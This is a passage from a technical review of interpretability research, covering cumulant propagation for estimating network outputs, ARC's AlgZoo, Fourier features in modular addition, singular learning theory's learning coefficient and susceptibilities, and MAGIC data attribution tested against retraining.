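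2. Pass through a weight matrix W. The vector of means μ becomes Wμ, and the covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ.
3. Pass through the ReLUs. Treat the input of each neuron as normal, with the mean and variance from step 2, and calculate the mean and variance of its output with a one-dimensional integral. Multiply the covariance of neurons i and j by cᵢcⱼ, where cᵢ is the probability that neuron i is on.
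4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every hidden layer, apply the last weight matrix and return the means.

Step 2 adds no error, but step 3 makes two approximations, one of which concerns the covariances. In the example with X and Y, each neuron is on half of the time, so step 3 turns a correlation of ρ into a covariance of ρ/4 and estimates the average product as 0.159 + ρ/4. For ρ = 0.5 this gives 0.284, while the correct value is 0.304. In a random network of width 256, the correlation between two different neurons is typically around 1/√256, or 0.06, which makes the error about 0.0003.

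The same rule would fail for a neuron paired with itself. With ρ = 1, it gives a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.34 at any network width, so step 3 calculates variances separately. Wu and colleagues extended this correction to higher orders and added a related one for odd orders. When they removed both corrections, the error no longer fell as width increased.

The other approximation treats each neuron's input as normally distributed. Suppose a neuron in the second layer receives z = ReLU(X) − ReLU(Y), with X and Y independent. This input has mean 0 and variance 0.68, and a normal distribution with the same mean and variance gives an average of 0.329 for ReLU(z). The correct average is 0.282, because z is exactly zero a quarter of the time. A neuron in a wide random network adds up hundreds of such terms, so by the central limit theorem its input is close to normal. Including higher cumulants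 corrects part of the remaining error. In this example, the fourth-order cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.313.

Accuracy and the computation required both increase with the highest order K that the program tracks. The squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ, but there are about nᴷ cumulants of order K, and passing them through a weight matrix takes about nᴷ⁺¹ operations. For K of 3 or more, storing them in factorised form saves another factor of n.

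With this saving, Wu and colleagues prove that the method achieves a squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε², while sampling takes n²/ε². The gain is therefore proportional to the width. The theorem has several conditions:

- The number of layers stays fixed while the width grows without limit.
- The activation functions are polynomials, which excludes ReLU, although Wu and colleagues believe that more work would remove this condition.
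- The target ε² is of order 1/n² or smaller, but does not shrink faster than every power of 1/n.
- The error is an average over random weights, so a particular network may do worse.

Without the factorised storage, the method is only guaranteed to match sampling.

### Experiments at width 256

The experiments tested the method on ReLU networks, which fall outside the theorem's conditions. Wu and colleagues obtained the true averages from about 17 billion samples per network and compared the two methods' squared error for the same number of arithmetic operations.

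| Hidden layers | Best versions of cumulant propagation against sampling |
|---|---|
| 1 | Exact |
| 2 | Error about 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | Error about 10 to 100 times smaller, and over 100 times in some cases |
| 8 | Worse than sampling once K reaches 4 |

With four hidden layers, cumulant propagation beat sampling at budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. Sampling that spreads the inputs out more evenly improved on simple sampling by at most about a factor of ten. Cumulant propagation's advantage was generally smaller when measured by running time, because the program spent most of its time on a few inefficiently coded operations.

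The method's main weakness is its dependence on depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows in proportion to (L/n)ᴷ, and their measurements roughly fit this. With K = 4, doubling the number of layers would make the squared error 16 times larger, whereas sampling error doesn't grow with depth. The method also does badly on narrow networks, where tracking more cumulants can even make the estimate worse. Nobody knows whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as depth increases without limit.

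In 2026 ARC opened a contest to improve on these estimators, with at least $100,000 in prizes. The contest's networks have 32 layers of width 256, according to a participant's post, *predicting a network without running*. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, allows sampling and mixed methods as well as mechanistic ones, so the rankings will also test ARC's expectation that the best algorithms avoid sampling. *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32* (James Henry, 2026) describes an entry meant to keep the method stable at this depth. Henry discloses that an AI model proposed experiments, wrote the code and drafted the text.

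### Rare outputs

Sampling is weakest when the event is rare. If an event has probability 1/(100N), N samples will contain no cases about 99% of the time, giving an estimate of zero, and one case about 1% of the time, giving an estimate 100 times too high. The root-mean-square error is ten times the true probability. Always guessing zero does better, since its error equals the true probability.

Wu and colleagues tested this by replacing the last ReLUs of a four-layer network with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability of crossing the threshold. Cumulant propagation with K = 3 took about as many operations as 5,695 samples. Its relative error was below 30% even for probabilities of about two in a million, 100 times lower than 1/5,695. It beat every alternative they tried until the probabilities were almost 10,000 times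 lower than 1/5,695. For still rarer events, no method did much better than guessing zero.

One alternative in the comparison used samples to estimate the mean and variance of the input to the threshold and assumed a normal distribution. Adding the third-order cumulant improved the resulting estimate, and calculating the cumulants from the weights instead of from samples improved it further. The advantage therefore comes partly from describing the distribution's shape better and partly from more accurate cumulants.

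The evidence from trained models is less favourable to mechanistic methods. In *Low probability estimation*, an October 2025 talk, Jacob Hilton of ARC compared methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs from small transformer language models. The best method was importance sampling, which searches for inputs that tend to produce the rare output and then corrects for the bias this introduces. Extrapolating from a distribution fitted to the model's activations did less well, though both beat naive sampling. Importance sampling uses the model's internals to guide its search, but it still runs the model on sampled inputs, so it does not produce a mechanistic estimate in ARC's sense.

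Better estimates of rare events could also change training. A rare disaster may never occur during ordinary training and so never be penalised, but a formula for its probability can guide training before it has ever happened. As a first test, Wu and colleagues trained a small network to imitate a random one by minimising a mechanistic estimate of the difference between them. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because their estimates are reliable only for random weights, and the weights stop being random once training begins.

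### AlgZoo and trained networks

Training selects weights that work well together, so treating them as unrelated can miss what makes the network successful. ARC's post *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes random networks as part of the "base case" of an argument by induction, and trained networks as an "inductive step" that ARC expects to be much harder. By late 2025, ARC had made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second layer of weights is trained.

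ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) shows that the difficulty appears even in very small models. It is a collection of trained models with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks on short sequences. The largest model that ARC believes it more or less understands has 32 parameters.

The best-studied task is to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The models are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a few hidden neurons after each. The smallest model has ten parameters and two hidden neurons. It reads sequences of only two numbers, so it just has to find the position of the smaller one.

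In a version that ARC built by hand, the two neurons hold ReLU(a) and ReLU(−a) after the network reads a. The first equals a when a is positive, the second equals −a when a is negative, and each is otherwise 0, so the first minus the second is always a. When the network reads b, it uses this difference to compute ReLU(b − a) and ReLU(a − b). The output layer subtracts one from the other to give the first position a score of b − a and the second a score of a − b. For the sequence (3, 5), the scores are 2 and −2, and the network correctly picks the first position.

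In the trained model, the second score minus the first equals pa − qb, where p and q are positive numbers that depend on which of six regions of the plane contains (a, b). This difference should be positive exactly when a is larger than b. In four of the regions, simple checks on the weights show that it has the right sign. The other two contain the line a = b, so p and q must be almost equal there. They agree to within about one part in 2,048 (2¹¹).

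The model's boundary is therefore tilted away from the correct line by about 1/4,096 of a radian on each side of the origin. When a and b are independent standard normal numbers, every direction in the plane is equally likely. The error rate is then the share of the full circle that lies between the two lines:

(1/2,048) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000.

The estimate is very close to the measured error rate. It took only a few operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to reach the same precision.

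The surprise comes to about 40 bits. Fourteen come from checking the signs and sizes of parameters, four from checking which of p and q is larger in each of four regions, and 22 from the two near-equalities, at 11 bits each. ARC considers it plausible that training applied about this much selection, and concludes that it fully understands the model. But ARC did not measure the amount of selection, so the match is an informed guess.

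Checking every region works only because there are six. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of inputs the network processes. For the 32-parameter model, which reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling.

The next model that ARC studied closely has 432 parameters and 16 hidden neurons, and it takes sequences of ten numbers. It is right 95.3% of the time. Parts of it are easy to follow. For example, the values of two neurons add up to the largest number so far, provided that it is positive. At each step, one neuron holds the previous maximum and the other holds any increase. For the sequence 3, 5, 4, they go from (0, 3) to (3, 2) to (5, 0), with sums of 3, 5 and 5. Other neurons hold the maximum with one earlier number left out, which helps to locate the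 second-largest number. ARC used this idea to build a network with 22 hidden neurons that is right 99% of the time.

But most of the other neurons in the trained model have many connections and no such simple description, and the errors in the approximate descriptions add up. ARC therefore has no good estimate of the model's accuracy from its weights. It has published the model as a challenge and would regard an estimate that matches sampling as a major breakthrough, even though sampling only a thousand random sequences gives the accuracy with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points.

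People who took up the challenge have since described more of the model. One account closely predicts the activity of four neurons from the largest number so far, the second-largest, and the time since the largest appeared. Another describes how the hidden state moves along a spiral that encodes position. Both rely partly on patterns observed while running the model. No one has yet used either to derive an estimate from the weights, so the 432-parameter model apparently remains unexplained by ARC's standard.

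### Selected arguments and missing guarantees

An estimate can be too high or too low. A compact proof that a model's accuracy is at least 70% rules out a true accuracy of 60%, but an estimate of 70% does not. Assuming independence by default also fails in a predictable way, because any connection that nobody has found is treated as absent. This matters most for safety claims, where the danger may lie in such a connection.

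Someone who chooses which arguments to present can also skew an estimator's result without saying anything false. Suppose a network adds two products of the kind in the first example, one with equal inputs and one with opposite inputs. The true average of the sum is 0.5 + 0 = 0.5.

| Arguments the estimator receives | Estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.318 |
| The second pair is opposite | 0.159 |
| The first pair is equal | 0.659 |
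| Both | 0.5 |

The argument about the second pair is true, but it moves the estimate further from the correct value. Adding a true premise to a proof can never make a valid bound invalid. An adviser who wanted a low estimate, however, could give the estimator only the arguments that lower it.

One of ARC's two replies comes from its work on heuristic explanations, where it hopes to make conclusions robust by searching for structure thoroughly enough that no important argument is missing. This would deal with selection, since an estimator given both arguments in the table gets the right answer, but it requires a way to tell when a search has been thorough enough. Surprise accounting offers one if the amount of selection in training is known.

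*Competing with sampling* gives the other reply, that the explanation should come from an algorithm that follows the whole training run, not from an adviser with an interest in the result. A solution to the "train and explain" version would by definition be accurate on average over training runs, even if the estimator could not verify the explanation. ARC argues that requiring verification would be too demanding. Training might try many sets of weights and keep one whose average output is unusually high by chance. The explaining algorithm would have tracked this and could report it, but there may be no short proof of it. An estimator that could not rely on such reports might take longer by a factor equal to the size of the model, which ARC doubts is feasible in practice.

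This reply answers the objection only if such an explaining algorithm exists, and ARC has not yet found one for any deep trained network. An average over training runs is also weaker than a statement about one model. If the root mean square error over runs is δ, up to 1% of runs could still produce a model with an error of 10δ or more. A developer could not tell from the average whether their model was one of these.

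For common events, the developer can check an estimate by sampling, which gives a confidence interval that doesn't depend on whether the explanation is misleading or incomplete. For a failure that occurs once in a billion runs, this check requires too many samples, so the developer has to trust the algorithm that produced the explanation and rely on how accurate the method has been for events common enough to count.

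## Can the learning algorithm explain what a network has learned?

Networks trained on modular addition develop waves in their weights in run after run. By studying one set of weights, an interpreter can work out what the waves do, but not why training produced them or whether the next run will produce them too. Those questions call for a theorem of the form

for every network that this procedure yields on this data, property P holds.

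Someone who has such a theorem knows what to look for before examining a network. But the theorem applies only to networks that meet its conditions, and it doesn't describe how those networks may differ from one another. For example, some of Wu and colleagues' permutation networks did not fit the common explanation, and finding out how they differed required examining their weights.

### Margins and Fourier features

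Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, proved a theorem close to this form for addition modulo a prime p. Their network has one hidden layer, no biases, and the activation x² instead of ReLU. Given the numbers a and b, a neuron adds

(u_a + v_b)² w_c

to the logit of the answer c, where u, v and w are lists of p weights each. The network's margin on a pair (a, b) is the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit of any wrong answer. Its margin on the whole data set is the smallest of these.

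Doubling every weight multiplies all logits by eight, so margins are comparable only between networks of the same size. Morwani and colleagues measure size by the L₂,₃ norm, which is the cube root of the sum of the cubed Euclidean lengths of the neurons' weight vectors. If the data contain all p² pairs, the hidden layer has at least 4(p − 1) neurons and the norm is at most 1, the largest possible margin is

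√(2/27) / (√p · (p − 1)).

Every network that reaches this margin has two properties:

- Each neuron uses a single frequency k. Its weights are u_a = r cos(2πka/p + φ_u), v_b = r cos(2πkb/p + φ_v) and w_c = r cos(2πkc/p + φ_w), with φ_u + φ_v = φ_w.
- Each frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 occurs in at least one neuron.

These waves are called Fourier features. Each neuron has a single frequency because splitting its weights between frequencies reduces its average contribution to the lead of the right answer. That contribution is a sum over frequencies, where each term is the product of the strengths of u, v and w at that frequency. Splitting the weights equally between two frequencies divides each strength by √2, so each product falls to about 0.35 of its single-frequency value and the two together give about 0.71 of it.

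The network needs all the frequencies because a single frequency separates neighbouring answers poorly. Suppose p = 71 and the logit of c is a sum of 35 cosines of the form cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). If all 35 have the same frequency, the logit of the right answer is only 0.14 higher than that of the closest wrong one. If each has a different frequency, the cosines add up to 35 for the right answer and −0.5 for every wrong one, so the difference is 35.5.

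The unusual norm lets the proof distribute weight among the frequencies without increasing it, because scaling a neuron by s multiplies both its output and its share of the cubed norm by s³. This step would fail with ordinary L₂ regularisation, which penalises the sum of squared weights, because larger neurons would produce more output per unit of penalty.

A network can get every answer right without using waves. Morwani and colleagues construct a lookup table from 2p² neurons, two for each pair of inputs, that is always right and favours no frequency. For p = 71, the best margin this table can have is about a sixth of the maximum, so the preference for Fourier features comes from maximising the margin.

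An earlier theorem by Wei and colleagues connects the margin to training. Suppose training minimises cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, plus a small penalty on the norm. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the normalised margin of the best possible solution approaches the maximum. Morwani and colleagues compared their prediction with networks of 500 neurons, trained for 40,000 steps with p = 71.

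| | Theorem | Trained with x² and L₂,₃ penalty | Trained with ReLU and L₂ penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | Maximal | Approaches the maximum | Not covered |
| Strongest frequency's share of a neuron's power | 1 | Almost exactly 1 | Mostly around 0.9 |
| Frequencies in use | All 35 | All 35, about equally often | All 35, about equally often |

The results in the middle column confirm the theorem under the conditions it assumes, though Morwani and colleagues doubled the learning rate ten times, from 0.05 to 51.2, to speed up the end of training. The theorem does not cover the ReLU network, whose neurons are only nearly pure. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the result to sums of more than two numbers, again for a maximum-margin solution.

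### From the best solution to the training run

Gradient descent may never reach the solution the theorem describes. Morwani and colleagues acknowledge that, for networks like theirs trained without a penalty, the known guarantees show only that training converges to a point satisfying the necessary conditions for a maximum, which may not be the global maximum. Convergence to the global maximum has been proved for some infinitely wide networks, but the proof requires the output to grow with the square of the weights, and in their networks it grows with the cube.

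He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, object that the L₂,₃ penalty is not standard, and analyse training itself. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies. In a simplified model of training with the activation x², the frequency that starts strongest and best aligned in phase grows exponentially faster than the others and comes to dominate the neuron. This explains why a neuron's frequency differs between runs, which the margin theorem does not explain. They also trained ReLU networks for p = 23 using AdamW, a common optimiser. The 512 neurons used all 11 frequencies, and the phase of a neuron's output weights was twice that of its input weights. The margin theorem gives the same relation when the two input phases are equal.

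Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, point out that the theorem describes the final solution but not when its structure forms. They trained 20 ReLU networks with p = 31 and a different optimiser. During a stretch of training chosen in advance, the networks got every training pair right and the training loss varied by less than 8%, yet accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90%. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also prove that this can happen, but only from starting weights they constructed for the purpose. Someone interpreting a network therefore cannot treat a flat training loss as evidence that its features have settled.

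The margin theorem can still be applied to an individual network, because its margin can be computed by running it on all p² pairs. If the normalised margin were exactly maximal, the theorem would imply that the waves are present, with no need to look for them in the weights. But trained networks only come close to the maximum, and the theorem does not limit how far a nearly optimal network can depart from the predicted form.

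### The learning coefficient

Few tasks are symmetrical enough for anyone to solve for the best network. Singular learning theory, which Watanabe developed, applies to a much wider class of models but gives less detail about each. It treats learning as Bayesian inference. A prior φ(w) assigns a probability density to every setting w of the weights, and n examples with average loss Lₙ(w) multiply this density by exp(−nLₙ(w)). After rescaling, the result is the posterior. The free energy of a region B of weights is

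Fₙ(B) = −log ∫_B exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw,

so regions with lower free energy are more probable. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, use an approximation that holds for a small region around a solution w* when n is large:

Fₙ ≈ nLₙ(w*) + λ(w*) log n.

The first term measures how badly the solution fits the data. The second penalises complexity, which is measured by λ, the local learning coefficient. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than another, but its λ is higher by 5. With 1,000 examples, the better fit lowers its free energy by 10 while the complexity raises it by about 35, so the posterior favours the simpler solution. With 10,000 examples, the better fit lowers it by 100 while the complexity raises it by about 46, so the posterior favours the more complex solution.

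The definition of λ relies on volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights near w* whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. A low λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so the loss is flat around the solution.

For the loss w₁² + w₂², the weights within ε of the minimum form a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1. The loss (w₁w₂)² is within ε of zero wherever |w₁w₂| is at most √ε. In the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, this region is a cross along the two axes with area

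4√ε · (1 + ½ log(1/ε)).

For small ε the logarithmic part dominates, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

| ε | Area for w₁² + w₂² | Area for (w₁w₂)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.031 | 1.3 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00031 | 0.22 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000031 | 0.032 |

The second loss arises in a network that computes w₂w₁x and should output zero. If either weight is zero, the other can take any value without affecting the output. When the weights have no such freedom, λ is half the number of weights. The weights of neural networks have a great deal of this freedom, so the number of weights is a poor measure of a network's complexity.

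### Estimating λ during training

Nobody can compute V(ε) directly for a large network. Lau and colleagues instead sample weights near w* and measure how much the loss rises on average:

λ̂ = nβ · [average of Lₙ over the samples − Lₙ(w*)], with β = 1/log n.

The sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), takes training steps with added noise, and a pull of strength γ keeps the weights close to w*. Other mathematicians had already derived the exact values of λ for deep linear networks, which have no activation functions. The estimates matched these values in networks of up to 100 million weights.

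Lau and colleagues also estimated λ for ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10. A higher learning rate, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with a lower λ and a higher test accuracy, even when the training loss had fallen to zero and no longer differed between runs. The true values of λ are unknown here, so only the comparison between runs is informative.

Estimates of λ have also helped researchers divide training into stages. Lau and colleagues describe work by Chen and colleagues on a small model in which the loss and λ moved in steps in opposite directions. Hoogland and colleagues used the estimates to detect transitions as transformer language models learned to use patterns from earlier in the text. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) uses the same theory to study grokking, in which a network generalises long after it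 has fitted its training data, on modular addition. An interpreter can use a jump in λ to choose which checkpoints to compare. But λ is a single number, so it does not show which part of the network changed or what that part now computes.

### Linking parts of a network to patterns in the data

Susceptibilities supply some of this missing detail. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, ask how a part C of a network, such as an attention head, would respond if the training data contained slightly more of something. Let φ_C be the rise in the overall loss when only the weights of C move away from their trained values. If a share h of the data comes from a new source, the susceptibility is

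χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ_C⟩/dh at h = 0 = −Cov(φ_C, ΔL),

where ⟨φ_C⟩ is the average of φ_C over the posterior, and ΔL is the loss on the new source minus the loss on the original data. The right-hand side involves only the original posterior, so no retraining is necessary. The new source can be a single token in its context. If φ_C is replaced by the loss on a test input, χ becomes a form of influence function, a tool for tracing predictions to training data.

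Once the average over all tokens has been subtracted, the sign of χ indicates what the head does. If changes to a head that harm the model overall also make a certain token less likely, the covariance is positive and χ is negative. Baker and colleagues interpret this as the head supporting that token. A positive χ suggests that the head works against it.

They applied this to a transformer with three million parameters and 16 attention heads in two layers, using 20,000 tokens from each of several data sets. For each layer, they arranged the susceptibilities in a table of tokens by heads and used principal component analysis to look for its main patterns. The strongest pattern, which accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second, was nearly the same for every head and separated the beginnings of words from their endings.

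The second pattern separated the induction circuit from the other heads. This circuit continues repeated text, so if "Prior Art" has occurred before, it predicts "Art" after "Prior". Earlier researchers had identified its five heads, three in the first layer and two in the second. All five lay on one side of the pattern and the other 11 on the opposite side, and the result held in four independently trained models. There are 1,568 ways to choose three heads from eight and two from another eight, so the split is unlikely to be due to chance. But the pattern accounts for only 1.83% of the variance in the first layer and 0.39% in the second, so someone who did not already know the circuit might have overlooked it.

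Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, tried the method without a known circuit to guide them. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters, and grouped tokens with similar values. They found 510 interpretable clusters, such as the exponent 2 in formulas, words that begin a sentence, and opening brackets after a function name. The clusters remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

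Half of them matched features of sparse autoencoders. Those autoencoders came from a different model, Pythia-70M, so some mismatches may reflect differences between the models.

The explanation Gordon and colleagues offer for the clusters starts from the data. They break the statistics of text down into modes, which are patterns linking contexts to the tokens that follow. The susceptibility vector of token y in context x, with one entry per head, is then

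χ_xy = Σ s_αβ(xy) · χ_αβ − χ̄.

The numbers s_αβ measure how strongly each pair of modes accounts for this token, and they depend only on the data. The vectors χ_αβ give the model's response to each pair, and χ̄ is a constant. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons therefore have similar susceptibilities. Tokens that follow their contexts for different reasons can also have similar susceptibilities if the model has not learned the pattern that distinguishes them. Computing the modes would require the full distribution of text, so the link between a particular cluster and a particular mode remains a hypothesis.

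### Is a posterior a good model of training?

Both λ and χ describe a Bayesian posterior, but engineers train networks by gradient descent. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) makes this point about susceptibilities, which are averages over a posterior around the current weights, not measurements of what happens when training continues. Without a second training run for comparison, they also do not show whether the response would be the same each time.

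However, Baker and colleagues, like Lau and colleagues, use a local posterior centred on the weights that training reached. A defender can therefore reply that λ and χ measure the loss around one network, regardless of how it was trained. The tests on linear networks support this reply, because the estimates of λ stayed accurate at solutions found by ordinary training.

The reply does not show that the free-energy formula predicts which solution training will find. In the ResNet18 experiment, changing the learning rate or the batch size changed the λ of the solution. The posterior depends on neither when the data and the prior are fixed, so this result counts against reading the formula literally as such a prediction. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) goes further than the formula and hypothesizes that the posterior can give more weight to some internal algorithms than to others that predict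 equally well. Even a proof of this would be about the posterior and would not establish which algorithm training finds.

Estimates also depend on the settings of the sampler. For the loss w₁² + w₂², the formula for λ̂ with exact sampling gives

λ̂ = 2nβ / (2nβ + γ).

With a weak pull γ, the estimate is close to the correct value of 1. With γ = 2nβ it is 1/2, which is the correct value for the much flatter loss (w₁w₂)². But if the pull is weak, the samples may move into a neighbouring region with a different λ. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that even the exact λ can fall when the neighbourhood grows, because the λ of a region is the smallest λ at any point in it.

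Baker and colleagues concede that the effect of these settings on susceptibilities "remains poorly understood". *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) chose the settings for a small modular-addition network by searching a grid that covered four orders of magnitude in step size. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) notes that the sampler needs many passes through the data to settle, and proposes a different measure of volume that needs few samples.

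The best safeguard is to check results against known answers, but these exist only for linear networks and a few other simple models. For transformers, the evidence is indirect. The induction circuit would probably not have appeared in four separate models if the settings had determined the result. This is better evidence for the pattern across heads than for the value of any single susceptibility. Researchers could strengthen the evidence by repeating the analysis with several values of γ and reporting which conclusions still hold.

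*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a significant gap between typical training and theoretical models of it. It lists several open questions, including what role small-batch noise plays, whether λ can predict changes in a model's capabilities or honesty, and whether susceptibilities can be used to find the change in training data that would produce a desired change in behaviour.

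Retraining can test the last question directly. *Patterning* (2026) uses susceptibilities to find the tokens that engage the induction circuit most strongly, then changes their weight in training to influence how the circuit forms. The calculation assumes that the response is proportional to the change in the data, an assumption that is reliable only for small changes. A convincing test would predict each head's response in advance and compare it with the responses measured in several retrained models, to also show how much the runs vary.

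## Can a prediction be traced to training data with a guarantee?

Suppose a network misses a fracture, and a radiologist suspects that one clinic's badly labelled images are to blame. Formally, the radiologist is asking what the network would have predicted if it had been trained without those images. Researchers use data attribution to try to answer such counterfactual questions, and they test the answers by retraining.

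Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, express the question with weights on the data. Each of the n training examples has a weight w_i that multiplies its loss during training, so a weight of 1 keeps the example and a weight of 0 removes it. Let f(w) be some measurement of the trained model, such as its loss on one test image. Removing a set S of examples changes this measurement by

f(1 − 1_S) − f(1),

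where 1 is a list of n ones, and 1_S has a one for each example in S and zeros elsewhere.

Retraining without S gives the exact answer for that set. But n examples have 2ⁿ subsets, so finding which examples matter requires a faster method. Training also involves random choices, such as the starting weights, so two runs on the same data usually give different models. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore fix these choices, so that f depends only on the data and the question concerns one particular model.

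### The influence function

The simplest estimate treats f as linear near the actual data set:

f(w) ≈ f(1) + Σ (∂f/∂w_i)(w_i − 1).

Removing example i changes f by about −∂f/∂w_i. Removing several examples changes it by about the sum of their separate effects. The list of these derivatives is the influence function.

The derivatives have a closed form if training minimises a convex (bowl-shaped) loss with a single lowest point θ. At this point the weighted gradients of the examples' losses cancel, so Σ w_i ∇ℓ_i(θ) = 0. If w_i changes slightly, θ must move to restore the balance. Differentiating the equation gives ∇ℓ_i + H · ∂θ/∂w_i = 0, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. If φ(θ) is the measurement as a function of the parameters, it follows that

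change in f when example i is removed ≈ ∇φ · H⁻¹∇ℓ_i.

For example, suppose we estimate a quantity θ from the numbers 1, 2 and 6 by minimising Σ ½(θ − x_i)². The sum is smallest at the mean, 3. The gradient for the number 6 is 3 − 6 = −3 and H is 3, so the formula predicts that removing 6 changes the estimate by −1. The mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the true change is −1.5. The formula underestimates the change because it uses the slope at full weight. If 6 has weight w, the mean is (3 + 6w)/(2 + w), and its slope with respect to w rises from 1 at w = 1 to 2.25 at w = 0.

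The error is smaller when the removed examples are a smaller part of the data. If we remove k of n numbers, the formula gives (n − k)/n of the true change in the mean, so its estimate is 1% too small if we remove 1% of the data and 20% too small if we remove 20%. Ilyas and Engstrom describe the estimates for convex problems as near-perfect for many choices of weights.

### Why the formula fails in deep networks

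The closed form requires training to reach a minimum and H to have an inverse. Deep networks often violate both conditions. Engineers usually stop training before the gradients cancel, and the loss is flat in many directions. For example, H has no inverse at the minimum (0, 1) of the loss (w₁w₂)² from the previous section. H is also too large to compute for a big network, so researchers approximate it.

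Ilyas and Engstrom cite Basu and colleagues (2021) and Bae and colleagues (2022) as evidence that the resulting estimates correlate only moderately with the results of retraining. They also cite Bae and colleagues as evidence that the estimates have large errors in the size of the predicted effects. These findings count against the approximations, but not necessarily against the derivative itself.

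In the example with three numbers, suppose training starts at θ = 0, subtracts 0.1 · Σ(θ − x_i) at each step, and stops after two steps. Then θ goes from 0 to 0.9 to 1.53. Without the 6, it goes from 0 to 0.3 to 0.54, so the true effect of removing the 6 is −0.99. The closed form gives (1.53 − 6)/3 = −1.49 because it assumes that training has converged.

MAGIC instead differentiates the training steps themselves. After the first step, the derivative with respect to the weight of the example 6 is 0.6. The second step keeps 70% of this, or 0.42, and adds 0.1 · (6 − 0.9) = 0.51. The total is 0.93, so the predicted change is −0.93. For a real network, MAGIC goes through the steps in reverse, which gives the derivative for every training example in a single pass.

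This requires a smooth training procedure, in which small changes to the weights on the data only slightly change the derivative. Many standard procedures are not smooth, and finding a smooth variant can take work. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the method can't account for the data used in those steps.

### How close the estimates come to retraining

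The usual measure is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers remove random subsets of a fixed size, retrain the model without each one, and compute the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses. A score of 1 means the ranking is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than chance. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) repeated the test of MAGIC with 300 retrained models for each removal fraction.

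| Test | Model | Score, 1% removed | Score, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | ResNet-9, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 | 0.96 | – |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma-2B, a language model, fine-tuned on instructions | 0.97 | – |
| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Chen and colleagues | Language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on stories | 0.995 | 0.996 |

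The earlier methods that Ilyas and Engstrom tested scored at most about 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B.

Predictions can score highly even when the predicted effects are the wrong size. In the example of the mean, predictions for removing a random 20% of the numbers get a perfect score even though every predicted change is 20% too small. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore also plotted predicted losses against actual ones for individual test examples, and found that MAGIC's predictions were close in absolute terms when they removed little data.

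For each prediction, MAGIC needs a separate pass that takes three to five times as much computation as training. Explaining 500 predictions therefore takes as much computation as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs. SPELL, a method by Chen and colleagues, reduces this by measuring weighted combinations of many predictions in one pass and estimating the separate influences from the results. With 100 passes for 500 predictions, it scored 0.45 on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 on the stories. It did better than the other methods they tried with that much computation, but much worse than a separate pass for each prediction.

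### Long runs and other seeds

Most of these tests cover fine-tuning or short training runs. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, applied MAGIC to language models that learned arithmetic from scratch. On a model with 86 million parameters, the derivative grew by at least 0.4% with each step that MAGIC traced back. Over 30,518 steps, it grew by a factor of more than 10⁵², which exceeds the range of ordinary 32-bit numbers (about 10³⁸). As a result, 45% of the scores were not finite numbers. Limiting the growth made the scores finite but not useful. Their correlations with retraining results in two runs were only 0.17 and 0.22, too low to distinguish from chance with 12 subsets per run.

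The method worked well over short stretches of training. In a model with 152 million parameters, Lee and colleagues attributed 100 steps at a time from four checkpoints and got scores from 0.86 to 0.99. These scores cover only the data in those 100 steps, not what the model had learned before. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) studied related methods, though not MAGIC, and also found that the error depends on the length of the run, as well as on the learning rate.

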